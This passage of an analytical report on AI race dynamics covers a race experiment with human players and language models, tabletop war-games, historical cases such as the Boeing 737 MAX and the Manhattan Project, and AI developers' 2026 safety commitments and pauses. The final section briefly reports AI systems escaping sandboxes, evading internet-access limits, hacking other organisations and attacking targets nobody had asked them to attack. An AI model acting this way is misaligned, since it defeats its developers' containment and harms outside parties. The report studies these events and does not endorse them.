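The results did not support the hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered before collecting any data. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but after the first round, players chose it 56% of the time at both levels. They also expected players' general attitude to risk to predict their choices. Before the race, each player picked one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70, but this choice did not predict how often they chose Unsafe.

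The researchers then added the group with a maximum risk of 10%, which chose Unsafe 64% of the time. This was significantly more often than the other two groups in a direct comparison, but the difference was not significant in regressions that controlled for players' backgrounds and the course of the race. The three groups also took part at different times between June 2024 and July 2025. South Africans made up 69% of players in the 10% risk group and 23% in the 60% risk group, so some of the difference may reflect who played.

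The main findings come from exploratory analyses, in which researchers look for patterns after seeing the data. The analyses cover 2,888 decisions by 338 players in 172 pairs.

The clearest pattern was that players tended to follow their rivals. In the fullest regression, among players who had chosen Safe in the previous round, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe in that round (a coefficient of 0.61). A player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 65% of the time.

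This may overstate how strongly players reacted to each other. Some pairs may have been more reckless than others from early in the race, which would make a rival's last move a good predictor even if nobody was responding to it. The preregistered regression allows for such differences between pairs and gives a coefficient of only 0.28, or odds about 1.3 times higher, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

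The paper's title comes from the claim that falling behind makes people reckless, but the evidence for this is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a third higher for each step they were behind. This result is barely significant, and it is not significant if the regression leaves out the player's first move. When a player had just chosen Unsafe, the estimate is reversed, and players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again. A simpler regression that doesn't separate these situations shows no clear effect of position.

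The rules also gave trailing players a reason other than fear to choose Unsafe. Only winners could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose could choose Unsafe in every remaining round, earn more and risk nothing. With a maximum risk of 90%, a player could even do better by losing. Against a rival who always chose Unsafe, a player who chose Safe once and Unsafe eight times would finish half a step behind and keep about 17 points, while one who matched the rival throughout would keep an average of 7. In reality, a dangerous system can harm a company and the people around it even if the company comes second.

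Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that policy should focus on reducing competitive pressure, rather than only on the risks that each developer faces. The experiment gives limited support for this advice because no one played without a rival or for a different prize. The results therefore don't show how much of the Unsafe play came from competition and how much from the better pay in each round.

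The experiment also leaves out the main reason for public concern about a race, which is harm to others. A winner's setback hurt neither the rival nor bystanders, so the results cannot show whether people would take more or less care if others shared the damage. The stakes were also low. The prize was worth £2, and players could earn at most £5 on top of a fixed £2 for about 20 minutes' work. Executives answer to investors and boards, and may have years to reconsider. The tendency to follow a rival could still carry over to real companies, since it also appears in many experiments with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but the percentages almost certainly would not.

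### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, compared the human players with seven language models in the same two-player game. Fernández Domingos and Han were among their co-authors. Each model played against itself, and the models differed widely in how often they chose Unsafe during the first five rounds:

| Player | Unsafe choices |
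|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Between 73% and 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano's average is close to the human one, but a rival's latest move was by far the best predictor of a person's next choice and one of the weakest predictors of the model's. People also varied more. Pham and colleagues found eleven common sequences of moves in the races, and human players showed all of them. Nearly all of the races by the two Claude models followed just two of these patterns, both of which began with both sides choosing Safe. A race among near-identical cautious players is much easier to keep safe than one among companies that differ.

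Claude Opus 5 also responded to risk far more sharply than people did. It chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. People still chose Unsafe more than half the time at 90%, even though two players who always did so would earn about a ninth of what two Safe players would. A simulated population of players who copy successful strategies shifts even more abruptly, from 98% Unsafe at a maximum risk of 60% to 2% at 90%. Most race models in this report assume that competitors respond to incentives, so the human results are a reason to doubt any exact threshold derived from them. A penalty just large enough to deter developers in these models might have little effect in practice.

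Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five copies of a model. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Neither rate rose steadily as rivals were added, though many of the mathematical models would predict that it would. But changing the size of the group also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions, so this is a poor test of those models.

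The language models are not reliable stand-ins for companies. Among the models tested for this, changing the description of the executive they were playing from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised Unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points. By contrast, the gamble people chose before the race had almost no relation to how they played. The models also had no money, jobs or lives at stake.

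It is unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers gave a detailed comprehension test to one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not among the seven. It was right 97% of the time when recalling the rules, but only 22% of the time when working out how a move would change the state of the race and 17% when calculating expected earnings. Larger models may do much better. The study suggests that if a company let a language model decide how much testing to skip, the wording of the model's instructions could matter more than the state of the race.

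### Acting out a race with governments

Neither study includes a government, but simulation games do, and they let players negotiate, spy, pass laws and break promises. In Intelligence Rising, teams play the United States, China and AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to build radically transformative AI. The game began in 2018 as a free-form exercise and became more structured in 2019. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, written by the game's three lead facilitators, draws lessons from 43 games played over about four years, beginning in September 2020.

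Races repeatedly made the simulated world less stable, and players often responded with international agreements that proved hard to maintain. Cybersecurity often mattered a great deal, and an unexpected crisis could change a game's direction. The facilitators came to regard international cooperation as crucial to avoiding catastrophe.

The finding that heavy state involvement can make a race more competitive is the most direct evidence from these games on whether governments make races worse. But the competition may have led to the state involvement rather than the other way round, because a government team that thinks it is losing has a strong reason to take control of its companies.

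The lessons of a tabletop game also depend on the assumptions of its facilitators, who decide how quickly research produces results, how dangerous careless development is and what happens when players try something the rules don't cover. If facilitators believe that a race without cooperation ends badly, such races are likely to end badly in their games. Players who know that a game is about the dangers of AI may also look for the cooperative solution they think the organisers have in mind. The games are useful for discovering moves that a mathematical model leaves out, such as stealing a rival's system or breaking a treaty, but much less useful for estimating how often such moves would happen.

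Later exercises have involved people with more government experience. The American research organisation RAND runs a series called Day After AGI, in which players act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. A facilitator plays the national security adviser. The players discuss what the crisis means for the country, consider options from their staff and agree on a recommendation for the president. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency.

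*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), a later report in the same series, covers ten exercises with 119 participants, including senior government officials. The scenario begins when a virus designed with AI is accidentally released and causes a pandemic. According to Girven, a member of the team, RAND held 52 two-hour sessions across nine scenarios in about a year, totalling more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players per session.

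RAND's players resemble real decision-makers more closely than online workers do, but they all play on the American side, so no rival team can speed up, retaliate or offer a deal in response. The exercises can show which measures officials turn to in an emergency, but not whether those measures would set off a race with another country.

Two other tabletop games, from a series called AI Futures, come closer to comparing governments. According to one person who played in both, the American leadership in the first game was far more competent, and far more worried about AI, than the players expected the real one to be. It led an international pause, and humanity won easily. In the second game, the Chinese government was the unusually competent and worried one, the other actors behaved as expected, and the AI systems won easily. The player attributed the difference to China having much less leverage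 than the United States.

The contrast suggests that it may matter which government is cautious, as well as whether any is. But this is one person's account of two games, and chance partly determined the AI's goals in the second. Different players or a different draw might have produced another result.

### How to test a government's policy

None of these experiments and games varied a government's policy while holding everything else constant. Fernández Domingos and Han's game could be adapted cheaply to do so. Researchers could set the maximum risk at 60% and randomly assign pairs to one of three sets of rules. The first would leave the game unchanged. In the second, an inspector would check half of all winners and take the prize from any who ever chose Unsafe. In the third, a sponsor that wants a winner quickly would double the prize.

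The table gives the average effect of choosing Unsafe once in a nine-round race against a rival who always chooses Safe:

| Rules | Earnings with no Unsafe round | Earnings with one Unsafe round | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No government | 59 | 103 | +44 |
| Inspector | 59 | 56 | −3 |
| Sponsor | 109 | 196 | +87 |

If players follow incentives, inspections should reduce Unsafe play and sponsorship should increase it. Both predictions are uncertain, because people in an existing experiment hardly responded when the maximum risk rose from 60% to 90%. If players vary as much as they did in that experiment, researchers would need about 90 people under each set of rules to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 10 percentage points. They might need up to twice as many, because the two members of a pair influence each other.

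Two more changes would fix weaknesses in the original experiment. A setback could wipe out the rival's earnings and cancel a donation to charity, so that recklessness harmed a competitor and the public. The researchers could also randomly give one player in some pairs a head start. Any first-round difference between leaders and laggards would then come from their position, because neither would have made a choice yet.

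This would test the effect of a policy, but not which policy a government would choose. To test that, some players would have to act as governments. Each would choose between the inspector and the sponsor for its own country's company, and would earn a bonus if that company won. A computer would play the rival government, picking one of the same two options at random and announcing its choice first. If players chose the sponsor more often after seeing the rival do so, this would support the fear that governments copy one another's haste. If they mostly chose the inspector anyway, this would be evidence against that fear.

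Tabletop games could use the same method with officials as players. The organisers would repeat one scenario many times and tell a random half of the government teams that the rival country had begun a crash programme. Judges who didn't know which version a team had received would record whether it chose to speed up its own developers. With 52 sessions, as many as RAND has held, the study could detect a large effect, such as a rise from 30% to 70% in the share of teams that did so, but would probably miss a small one.

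## Historical cases of competition, safety and the state

Governments and companies have competed with a country's survival or thousands of lives at stake, conditions that no experiment can reproduce. In four of the five cases below, a government joined the race, misjudged its rival or weakened its own safety checks. The fifth, the deregulation of American airlines, is a counterexample in which competition grew but accident rates did not rise.

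### The Manhattan Project

The United States kept building the atomic bomb after Germany, the rival it was racing, had given up. Many of the scientists had joined because they feared that Germany would get a bomb first. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist who came to the Los Alamos laboratory from Britain, wanted the bomb only to deter Hitler from using one. Rotblat writes in *Rotblat Account* that by the end of 1944 it was evident that the Germans had abandoned their project. He asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. In *Retrospective*, Holdren describes him as the only scientist who left on moral grounds.

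The others carried on and tested a bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. Rotblat recalled that their most common reason was curiosity about whether the calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought most were content to let others decide how to use their work. He also remembered General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, saying over dinner in March 1944 that the project's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an American ally. Rotblat wrote this about forty years later and didn't claim to remember the exact words.

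A government project started to beat one rival can outlive the rivalry, because by then it has other purposes and a staff who want to finish it. Secrecy made it harder to object. When the head of intelligence at Los Alamos confronted Rotblat's superior with a file of spying allegations against Rotblat, the intelligence head conceded that the file was worthless but still forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving.

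During the project, the physicist Edward Teller worried that the heat of a nuclear explosion might set off a fusion reaction in the atmosphere and end life on Earth. He privately urged the government to delay while physicists did more calculations, according to *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), an early draft of the paper on information and risk discussed above. The team concluded that this was unlikely, essentially because the heated air would lose energy faster than fusion could supply it. Some members still worried until the test was over.

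Emery et al. attribute the government's preference for speed partly to its uncertainty about German progress. That uncertainty may explain the pace of the early work, but not a test that took place after Germany's defeat. The physicists assessed the danger before the test, and their assessment was correct. But they worked for the project, and no independent body could have stopped the test if it had disagreed.

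Advocates of a national AGI programme most often take the Manhattan Project as their model, but the resemblance is limited. The bomb was meant to be destructive, and scientists could use known physics to calculate whether it would ignite the atmosphere. AI developers have no comparable way to calculate whether a more capable system will stay under control.

### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, American intelligence agencies predicted that it could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 presidential election. By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped lower the official estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, fewer than the United States had.

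President Eisenhower doubted that the missile gap existed, but some of his evidence came from secret spy flights, so he could not easily use it to reassure the public. Kennedy's government learned in its first year that there was no gap, but expanded the missile force anyway. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. By the time better information arrived, politicians had made promises and the programmes had supporters of their own, so it did not prevent the build-up.

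The effect on safety was indirect, because more missiles ready to launch meant more opportunities for an accident or a false alarm. Many historians also think that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly to make up for a gap that in fact favoured the Americans. If they are right, a mistaken belief about who was ahead helped to cause a real and very dangerous race.

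The political scientist Charles Glaser argues that many arms races wasted money and made war more likely, but that an arms build-up can make sense for a country that only wants security, for instance when attack is easier than defence. Advocates of racing to AGI could argue that AI will create such a situation. The missile gap shows that a decision to race can rest on faulty evidence, but it doesn't show that racing is always wrong.

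A satellite can photograph a missile launcher, but an AI model's abilities can't be seen from outside, so an overestimate of a rival's AI could last longer than an overestimate of its missiles. However, Chinese companies publish research and release models that anyone can test, so Americans know far more about Chinese AI than they knew about Soviet missiles in 1958.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) followed an 18-month investigation in which the committee obtained about 600,000 pages of records. It describes tremendous financial pressure on Boeing to compete with Airbus's new A320neo.

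Boeing responded by updating a design from the 1960s with larger engines. The engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added MCAS, software that pushes the nose down in certain conditions. The aircraft had two sensors to measure its angle to the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one. In both crashes that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down until the pilots lost control.

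Cost and schedule influenced many smaller decisions. In 2012, Boeing cut 2,000 hours from testing the aircraft's electronics. In 2013, managers rejected a system for cross-checking the aircraft's speed because of its cost and the risk that it might force airlines to train pilots in simulators. That June, employees agreed to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, since calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact".

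The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, let Boeing do much of the checking. It authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to act on its behalf. In a 2016 Boeing survey of these representatives, 39% of respondents said they perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. Four representatives knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated in a simulator, a delay the pilot considered catastrophic. Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. The committee found no evidence that any of the four representatives told the FAA, and the rules did not require Boeing to share the result.

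The FAA also failed where it kept its authority. In March 2016, Boeing's managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS. Within hours, the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee also documented FAA managers overruling their own safety experts at Boeing's request. In an internal survey, many FAA employees said the agency's senior safety officials cared too much about the industry's business goals.

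Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reports that the committee's Republicans called it partisan. Much of the evidence comes from Boeing's and the FAA's own documents, so partisanship is a weak reason to dismiss it. A greater problem is that the investigators studied an aircraft that had already crashed, so they could not show how much less pressure the representatives would have felt without the A320neo, or whether 39% was unusual. Boeing also made mistakes that a company without a rival could have made, such as misjudging how pilots would react.

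AI developers know more about their systems than any regulator does, which would tempt a government to delegate in the same way. The FAA and other countries' regulators grounded the 737 MAX within three days of the second crash, but AI may lack an equivalent remedy. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall one that the developer has published or a spy has stolen.

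### Lenders that chose their supervisor

Before the 2008 financial crisis, American banks could choose among several federal supervisors by changing their type of charter. This resembles the race between states that Brandeis described, except that the competitors were agencies of a single government.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency supervised the bank owned by Countrywide Financial, a giant mortgage lender, and the Federal Reserve supervised the parent company. American Banker's *Countrywide to Drop Bank Charter in Favor of OTS* reported that Countrywide planned to put $88.9 billion of assets under the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), a regulator some people considered more tolerant. The switch went through in the spring of 2007.

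Accounts differ on why Countrywide planned to become a thrift. According to National Mortgage News' *Countrywide Plans Thrift Conversion*, it wanted greater efficiency and a single main regulator. A 2008 *Washington Post* article, quoted by the blog Don the Libertarian Democrat (2008), reported that the company felt pressured by its existing supervisors and that the OTS promised more flexible oversight of its mortgage lending. Both accounts may be true. The OTS had a reason to be accommodating, because it was funded by fees from the banks it supervised and Countrywide was a valuable addition.

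Banks' ability to switch supervisors may also have weakened the ones they stayed with. The Center for Responsible Lending's *Neglect and Inaction* accuses both the OTS and the Comptroller's office of treating banks as customers and avoiding measures that might drive one to another agency. The Center campaigns against abusive lending, so it is not neutral, but the way the agencies were funded did create the incentive it describes.

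Countrywide's switch came too late to explain most of its losses, because house prices had already peaked and the company had made many of its risky loans under its previous supervisors. Washington Mutual is better evidence against the OTS, which was the bank's main federal regulator when it collapsed in 2008 with over $188 billion in insured deposits. A US Senate subcommittee used the bank as a case study in regulatory failure in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, and argued that uneven enforcement favours some firms and can endanger the whole economy. Yet lenders with other supervisors failed too, and none of these sources estimates how much of the crisis came from banks choosing their regulator. Congress thought the problem serious enough to pass a law in 2010 abolishing the OTS.

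Governments don't depend on supervision fees from AI developers, but they want the investment and jobs that developers bring. Risk accumulated in the banks for years while profits were high, so a lax supervisor could look competent until the crash. A government lenient with its AI developers might look equally successful for a long time.

### Airline deregulation

Until 1978, the federal government controlled U.S. airlines' fares and routes. It phased out these controls by 1983 but kept the FAA's safety rules. Critics expected airlines to pay for cheaper tickets by cutting maintenance and training.

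Early studies found no such effect on the accident record. *Fear of Flying?* (Rose 1991) reviews a comparison of 1970–78 with 1979–85, in which the older airlines' accidents per million departures fell by 54%. Accidents that began with equipment failure, the kind that poor maintenance should increase, fell by 71%. A passenger's risk of death on a domestic jet flight fell from 1 in 2.5 million in 1971–78 to 1 in 7.4 million in 1979–86. Another study found that airlines waited longer between engine overhauls but that engines were no more likely to shut down.

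These comparisons somewhat overstate how well safety fared under deregulation, because accident rates were already falling quickly before it. Savage (1999), in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States*, calculates that accidents per departure fell by 8.2% a year in the 1970s. At that pace, they would have fallen 40% in six years under any policy. In the 1980s, the improvement slowed to 2.1% a year. When Savage extended the trend of 1960–78 to 1996, the actual accident rate was well above it. Rose extended the trend of 1955–77 and found that accident rates stayed close to it until 1987, when they rose slightly above it. Her trend is probably less steep because it includes the late 1950s, when accident rates barely improved.

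Savage blames the slowdown on a lack of new safety technology and thinks it is a stretch to blame deregulation for that lack. It is therefore well established that accident rates did not rise, but less certain that they fell as far as they would have if fares had stayed controlled.

There are also signs of the mechanism the critics feared. Rose studied 35 airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that when an airline's profit margin rose by five percentage points, its accident rate was about 5% lower the following year, and its fatal accident rate more than 15% lower. The link was strongest among small and medium-sized airlines and may not have existed for the largest. Savage points out that three quarters of the data come from before deregulation, when richer airlines may simply have been quicker to buy safer jets. But in a 1986 survey by the pilots' union, half said their airline at least sometimes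 pressed them to fly when required equipment was out of order.

Savage estimates that deregulation caused between 9 and 12 extra deaths in the air each year:

| Cause | Extra deaths a year |
|---|---|
| Less experienced new airlines | 1.3 |
| Airlines in financial trouble | 2.5 |
| Small commuter aircraft replacing jets | 5.2 to 8 |

He also estimates that cheaper flights prevented 200 to 300 road deaths a year by getting people to fly instead of drive. A policy can therefore make the public much safer even if it makes an industry slightly less safe. AI may have similar benefits, for instance in medicine, but comparing yearly deaths works only if the worst possible accident is limited in size.

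The best evidence for a common minimum comes from the commuter airlines, which flew small aircraft on short routes. The FAA tightened their rules on maintenance, training and equipment in 1978, after years of preparation that had nothing to do with deregulation. Oster (2012) gives the number of passenger deaths per million boardings:

| Commuter airlines | 1970–78 | 1979–85 | 1986–88 |
|---|---|---|---|
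| Twenty largest | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| Next thirty | 3.27 | 1.21 | 0.33 |
| All others | 13.32 | 4.08 | 4.67 |

According to Oster, the largest airlines already did most of what the new rules required, and their safety record hardly changed at first. The airlines that had to improve did so dramatically, which is how a minimum standard should work. Better aircraft also contributed. Turboprops, which are more reliable than piston-engined aircraft, grew from 23% of the commuter fleet in 1978 to 72% in 1994.

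Customers did much less to enforce safety. Rose reviews studies in which a fatal crash reduced an airline's stock market value by an average of about 1.3% on the next trading day, and any loss of passengers mostly ended within two months. The clearest market penalty followed the 1979 crash of a DC-10 in Chicago. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, lost about 10% of its value in four days and another 10% when the FAA grounded all DC-10s. Investors may therefore have feared the regulator more than the loss of customers.

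### What separates the good outcome from the bad ones

Three safeguards recur in these cases: inspectors who are independent of the people they inspect, public information about failures, and a minimum standard that binds every competitor.

| Case | Who checked safety | What outsiders could see | Common minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | The project's own scientists | Nothing until after the bomb's use | None |
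| Missile gap | Each government checked its own weapons | Exaggerated estimates | None |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Boeing employees did much of it | Crashes, but not Boeing's worrying test results | Yes |
| Banks before 2008 | A supervisor the lender could choose | Profits first, losses years later | Partial, with uneven enforcement |
| Deregulated airlines | The FAA, with too few inspectors | Every serious accident | Yes |

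The airlines had the strongest combination, but the 737 MAX complicates the pattern in the table. The aircraft had to meet a common minimum standard, and both Boeing and the FAA have suggested that its certification complied with the rules. Such a standard offers little protection against a danger that the rule-makers did not foresee and the manufacturer does not disclose.

The airlines had a good safety record even though independent inspection was weak. The number of large airlines rose from 60 in 1978 to 148 in 1985, while the number of FAA inspectors per airline fell from 4 to 1.5. The agency admitted that it had mostly neglected routine inspections. Savage thinks the country was lucky to avoid major crashes at failing airlines in the early 1980s. He also suggests that these airlines may still have been benefiting from training and maintenance they had paid for in better years. If so,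 competition can erode safety for some time before accidents increase.

The same regulator oversaw both the airlines and Boeing, so other factors must also explain the difference in outcome. One is probably the novelty of the technology. After 1978, airlines mostly flew aircraft whose weaknesses engineers already understood, and inspectors could compare their maintenance with known requirements. MCAS was new, and only Boeing had the test results. Frontier AI is much more like MCAS, so access to a developer's internal tests matters more than a long list of rules.

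Public accident data also works best when accidents are small and fairly frequent. Airlines had enough of them for economists to measure trends, but AI catastrophes would be too rare and too severe to regulate this way. Near misses are a better measure. In Rose's data, a five-point rise in profit margin went with about 20% fewer reported safety incidents at the smallest airlines, compared with 5% fewer accidents across all airlines. Developers' reports of failed safeguards could provide a similar early warning, as long as reporting them did not put a developer at a competitive disadvantage.

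The state's own interest may matter more than any of these safeguards. When American officials let airlines compete on price, they had no foreign rival to beat, so they could keep the safety rules without fear of losing a race. In the Manhattan Project and the missile build-up, the government was a competitor and no higher authority could inspect it. The FAA and the OTS fell in between, because the FAA had become too close to the country's main aircraft manufacturer and the OTS needed fees from the banks it regulated.

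Although four of these five cases ended badly, they cannot be used to estimate how often government involvement goes wrong, because people remember them for how they ended. Congress spent 18 months investigating the 737 MAX because two of them crashed, and it has had no reason to do the same for an aircraft that Boeing or Airbus rushed into service without a disaster. Several things also changed at once in every case, so even a complete list of failures would not show how many of them competition caused. The airline case is enough to refute the claim that fiercer competition always makes an industry more dangerous, and the other cases show several ways in which a government can add to the danger. To estimate how often it does, researchers would have to choose their cases before knowing the outcomes. For example, they could take every airliner that the FAA has certified since 1978 and compare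 the accident records of those that faced a close rival with those that did not.

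## What AI developers have done under competition

OpenAI and Anthropic both weakened safety commitments between April 2025 and February 2026, and both companies' new terms refer to their rivals. From August 2026, both companies delayed training and releases, and their chief executives called for industry-wide limits. A race to the bottom would explain the weaker commitments, but it doesn't obviously explain the later actions, which gave rivals a chance to get ahead.

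### Shorter tests and conditional promises

In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety tests from months to days, according to eight people familiar with the tests. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and one of them said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. Some testers had less than a week with o3, which OpenAI was about to release. The newspaper's sources blamed competition. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

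Both accounts could be true. Automated tests can check for known dangers faster, but they are less likely to find the kind that took a person two months to discover. Without knowing the length and results of each test, outsiders can't tell whether the shorter ones missed anything.

Later that month, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the dangers it tests for and the safeguards it requires. A new clause lets the company adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

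The clause resembles the conditional strategy in *To regulate or not*, in which developers start safe and then copy a careless rival, except that OpenAI promises to lower its safeguards only part of the way to the rival's level. The condition about overall risk may not restrain OpenAI much, because once one dangerous system is available, a second may add little danger. A third developer could then truthfully say that its own system adds little danger too. Each developer would stay slightly more careful than the least careful one, whose safeguards would still set the level for the rest.

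In February 2026, Anthropic narrowed its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, quoted in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, it will delay a dangerous model "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". In Armstrong and colleagues' model with public information, a leader's caution likewise depends on the size of its lead.

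There is a reasonable argument for such a clause, since a developer that stops while less careful ones continue may give up its influence without making anyone safer. But if several developers adopt the same clause and none has a significant lead, none of them has to stop.

Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute and has long campaigned for regulation, told Axios that all the AI companies "succumb to the incentives". Yet customers sometimes reward restraint. Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download charts after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. This is weak evidence that competition would improve safety testing, because the public can understand a refusal much more easily than it can judge whether a week of tests was enough.

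The two clauses show that both companies expected to face a choice about whether to release a system with weaker safeguards because of a rival, and wanted the freedom to do so. They don't show that either company has done it.

### Calls for binding rules

In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each proposed limits that would also apply to their rivals. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model helps explain this behaviour.

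Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* contrasts the speed of AI with the slowness of political institutions. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a proposed law that Anthropic published alongside the essay. The law would require qualified outsiders to test the most capable models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. A government agency could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk. The law would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

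Anthropic had mainly supported laws that require companies to disclose information, but Amodei said that this was no longer enough. He cited his company's Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose hacking abilities had shown that frontier AI could threaten banks and infrastructure. He also wanted President Trump's executive order on AI to go further by making testing compulsory, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

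In a post, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed an international organisation that could coordinate "slowing frontier development when needed", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. In the same post, they listed building an automated AI researcher as one of OpenAI's three main goals.

Both proposals came before July 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their systems had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. Public alarm about those incidents therefore cannot explain why the companies first asked for a way to slow down.

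In July, employees of the leading developers published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on ways to slow frontier AI if that became necessary. Inc. Russia counted 1,178 signatures from staff at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter.

The signatories know far more than outsiders about how their companies make decisions. But they asked for the ability to slow down, and an employee could support that without believing that their own company was cutting corners. The number of signatures also doesn't show how many colleagues read the letter and declined to sign. The letter is better evidence of staff concern than of how any particular company tests its models.

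Executives have described the pressure more directly. Axios notes that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has warned that "race conditions" can drive reckless decisions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that a race to the bottom can make the risks of AI more acute, but he gave two other reasons for changing his mind in favor of slowing down. AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and the OpenAI incident had shown that a large group of AI agents could attack targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group might be able to take over the entire internet.

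He also said that a slowdown had made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones, so developers would have had no good use for the extra time. By 2026, he believed that another year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. Someone could reach that view even if competition had not changed.

Altman had criticised the 2023 proposal for a six-month pause. In the summer of 2026, he said that society might need AI to slow down, and that the hard part had been finding a way to do this without shutting out smaller competitors or making the leading companies look as if they were colluding. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI still opposed direct state regulation of models at that point and preferred to have independent industry bodies check them. Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*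 reports that by 14 September Altman had welcomed a federal framework with the same safety requirements for every developer. He added that companies shouldn't wait for a law before acting.

### The pauses and delays of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic announced these measures between August and November:

| Announced | Developer | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks |
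| 18 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August |
| Late September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | Until it was confident in extra safeguards |
| 28 September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved, but version 6.2 came out by late November |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Initial training of its next model | At least six weeks |
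| 30 November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until it is better at detecting misuse |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model to help build later ones | 14 days |

OpenAI's August pause affected reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) links the pause to an unreleased model that had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The company used the time to secure its research environments and monitor them more closely. "We wanted to take the time necessary to meet those standards," OpenAI wrote in a post quoted in *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* (PYMNTS).

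The September pause also followed a containment failure in which an agent in training got round limits on its internet access. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, that the pause had done real harm to the company's competitive position, but they did not quantify it.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. In *AI #188*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) attributed the decision to alignment failures. This is probably the clearest case of a developer giving up a product for safety, since OpenAI had already built the model and planned to release it. But the sacrifice was limited, because OpenAI released a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol, at about the same time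 and the next version of Astra less than two months later, as Mowshowitz mentions in *AI #196*.

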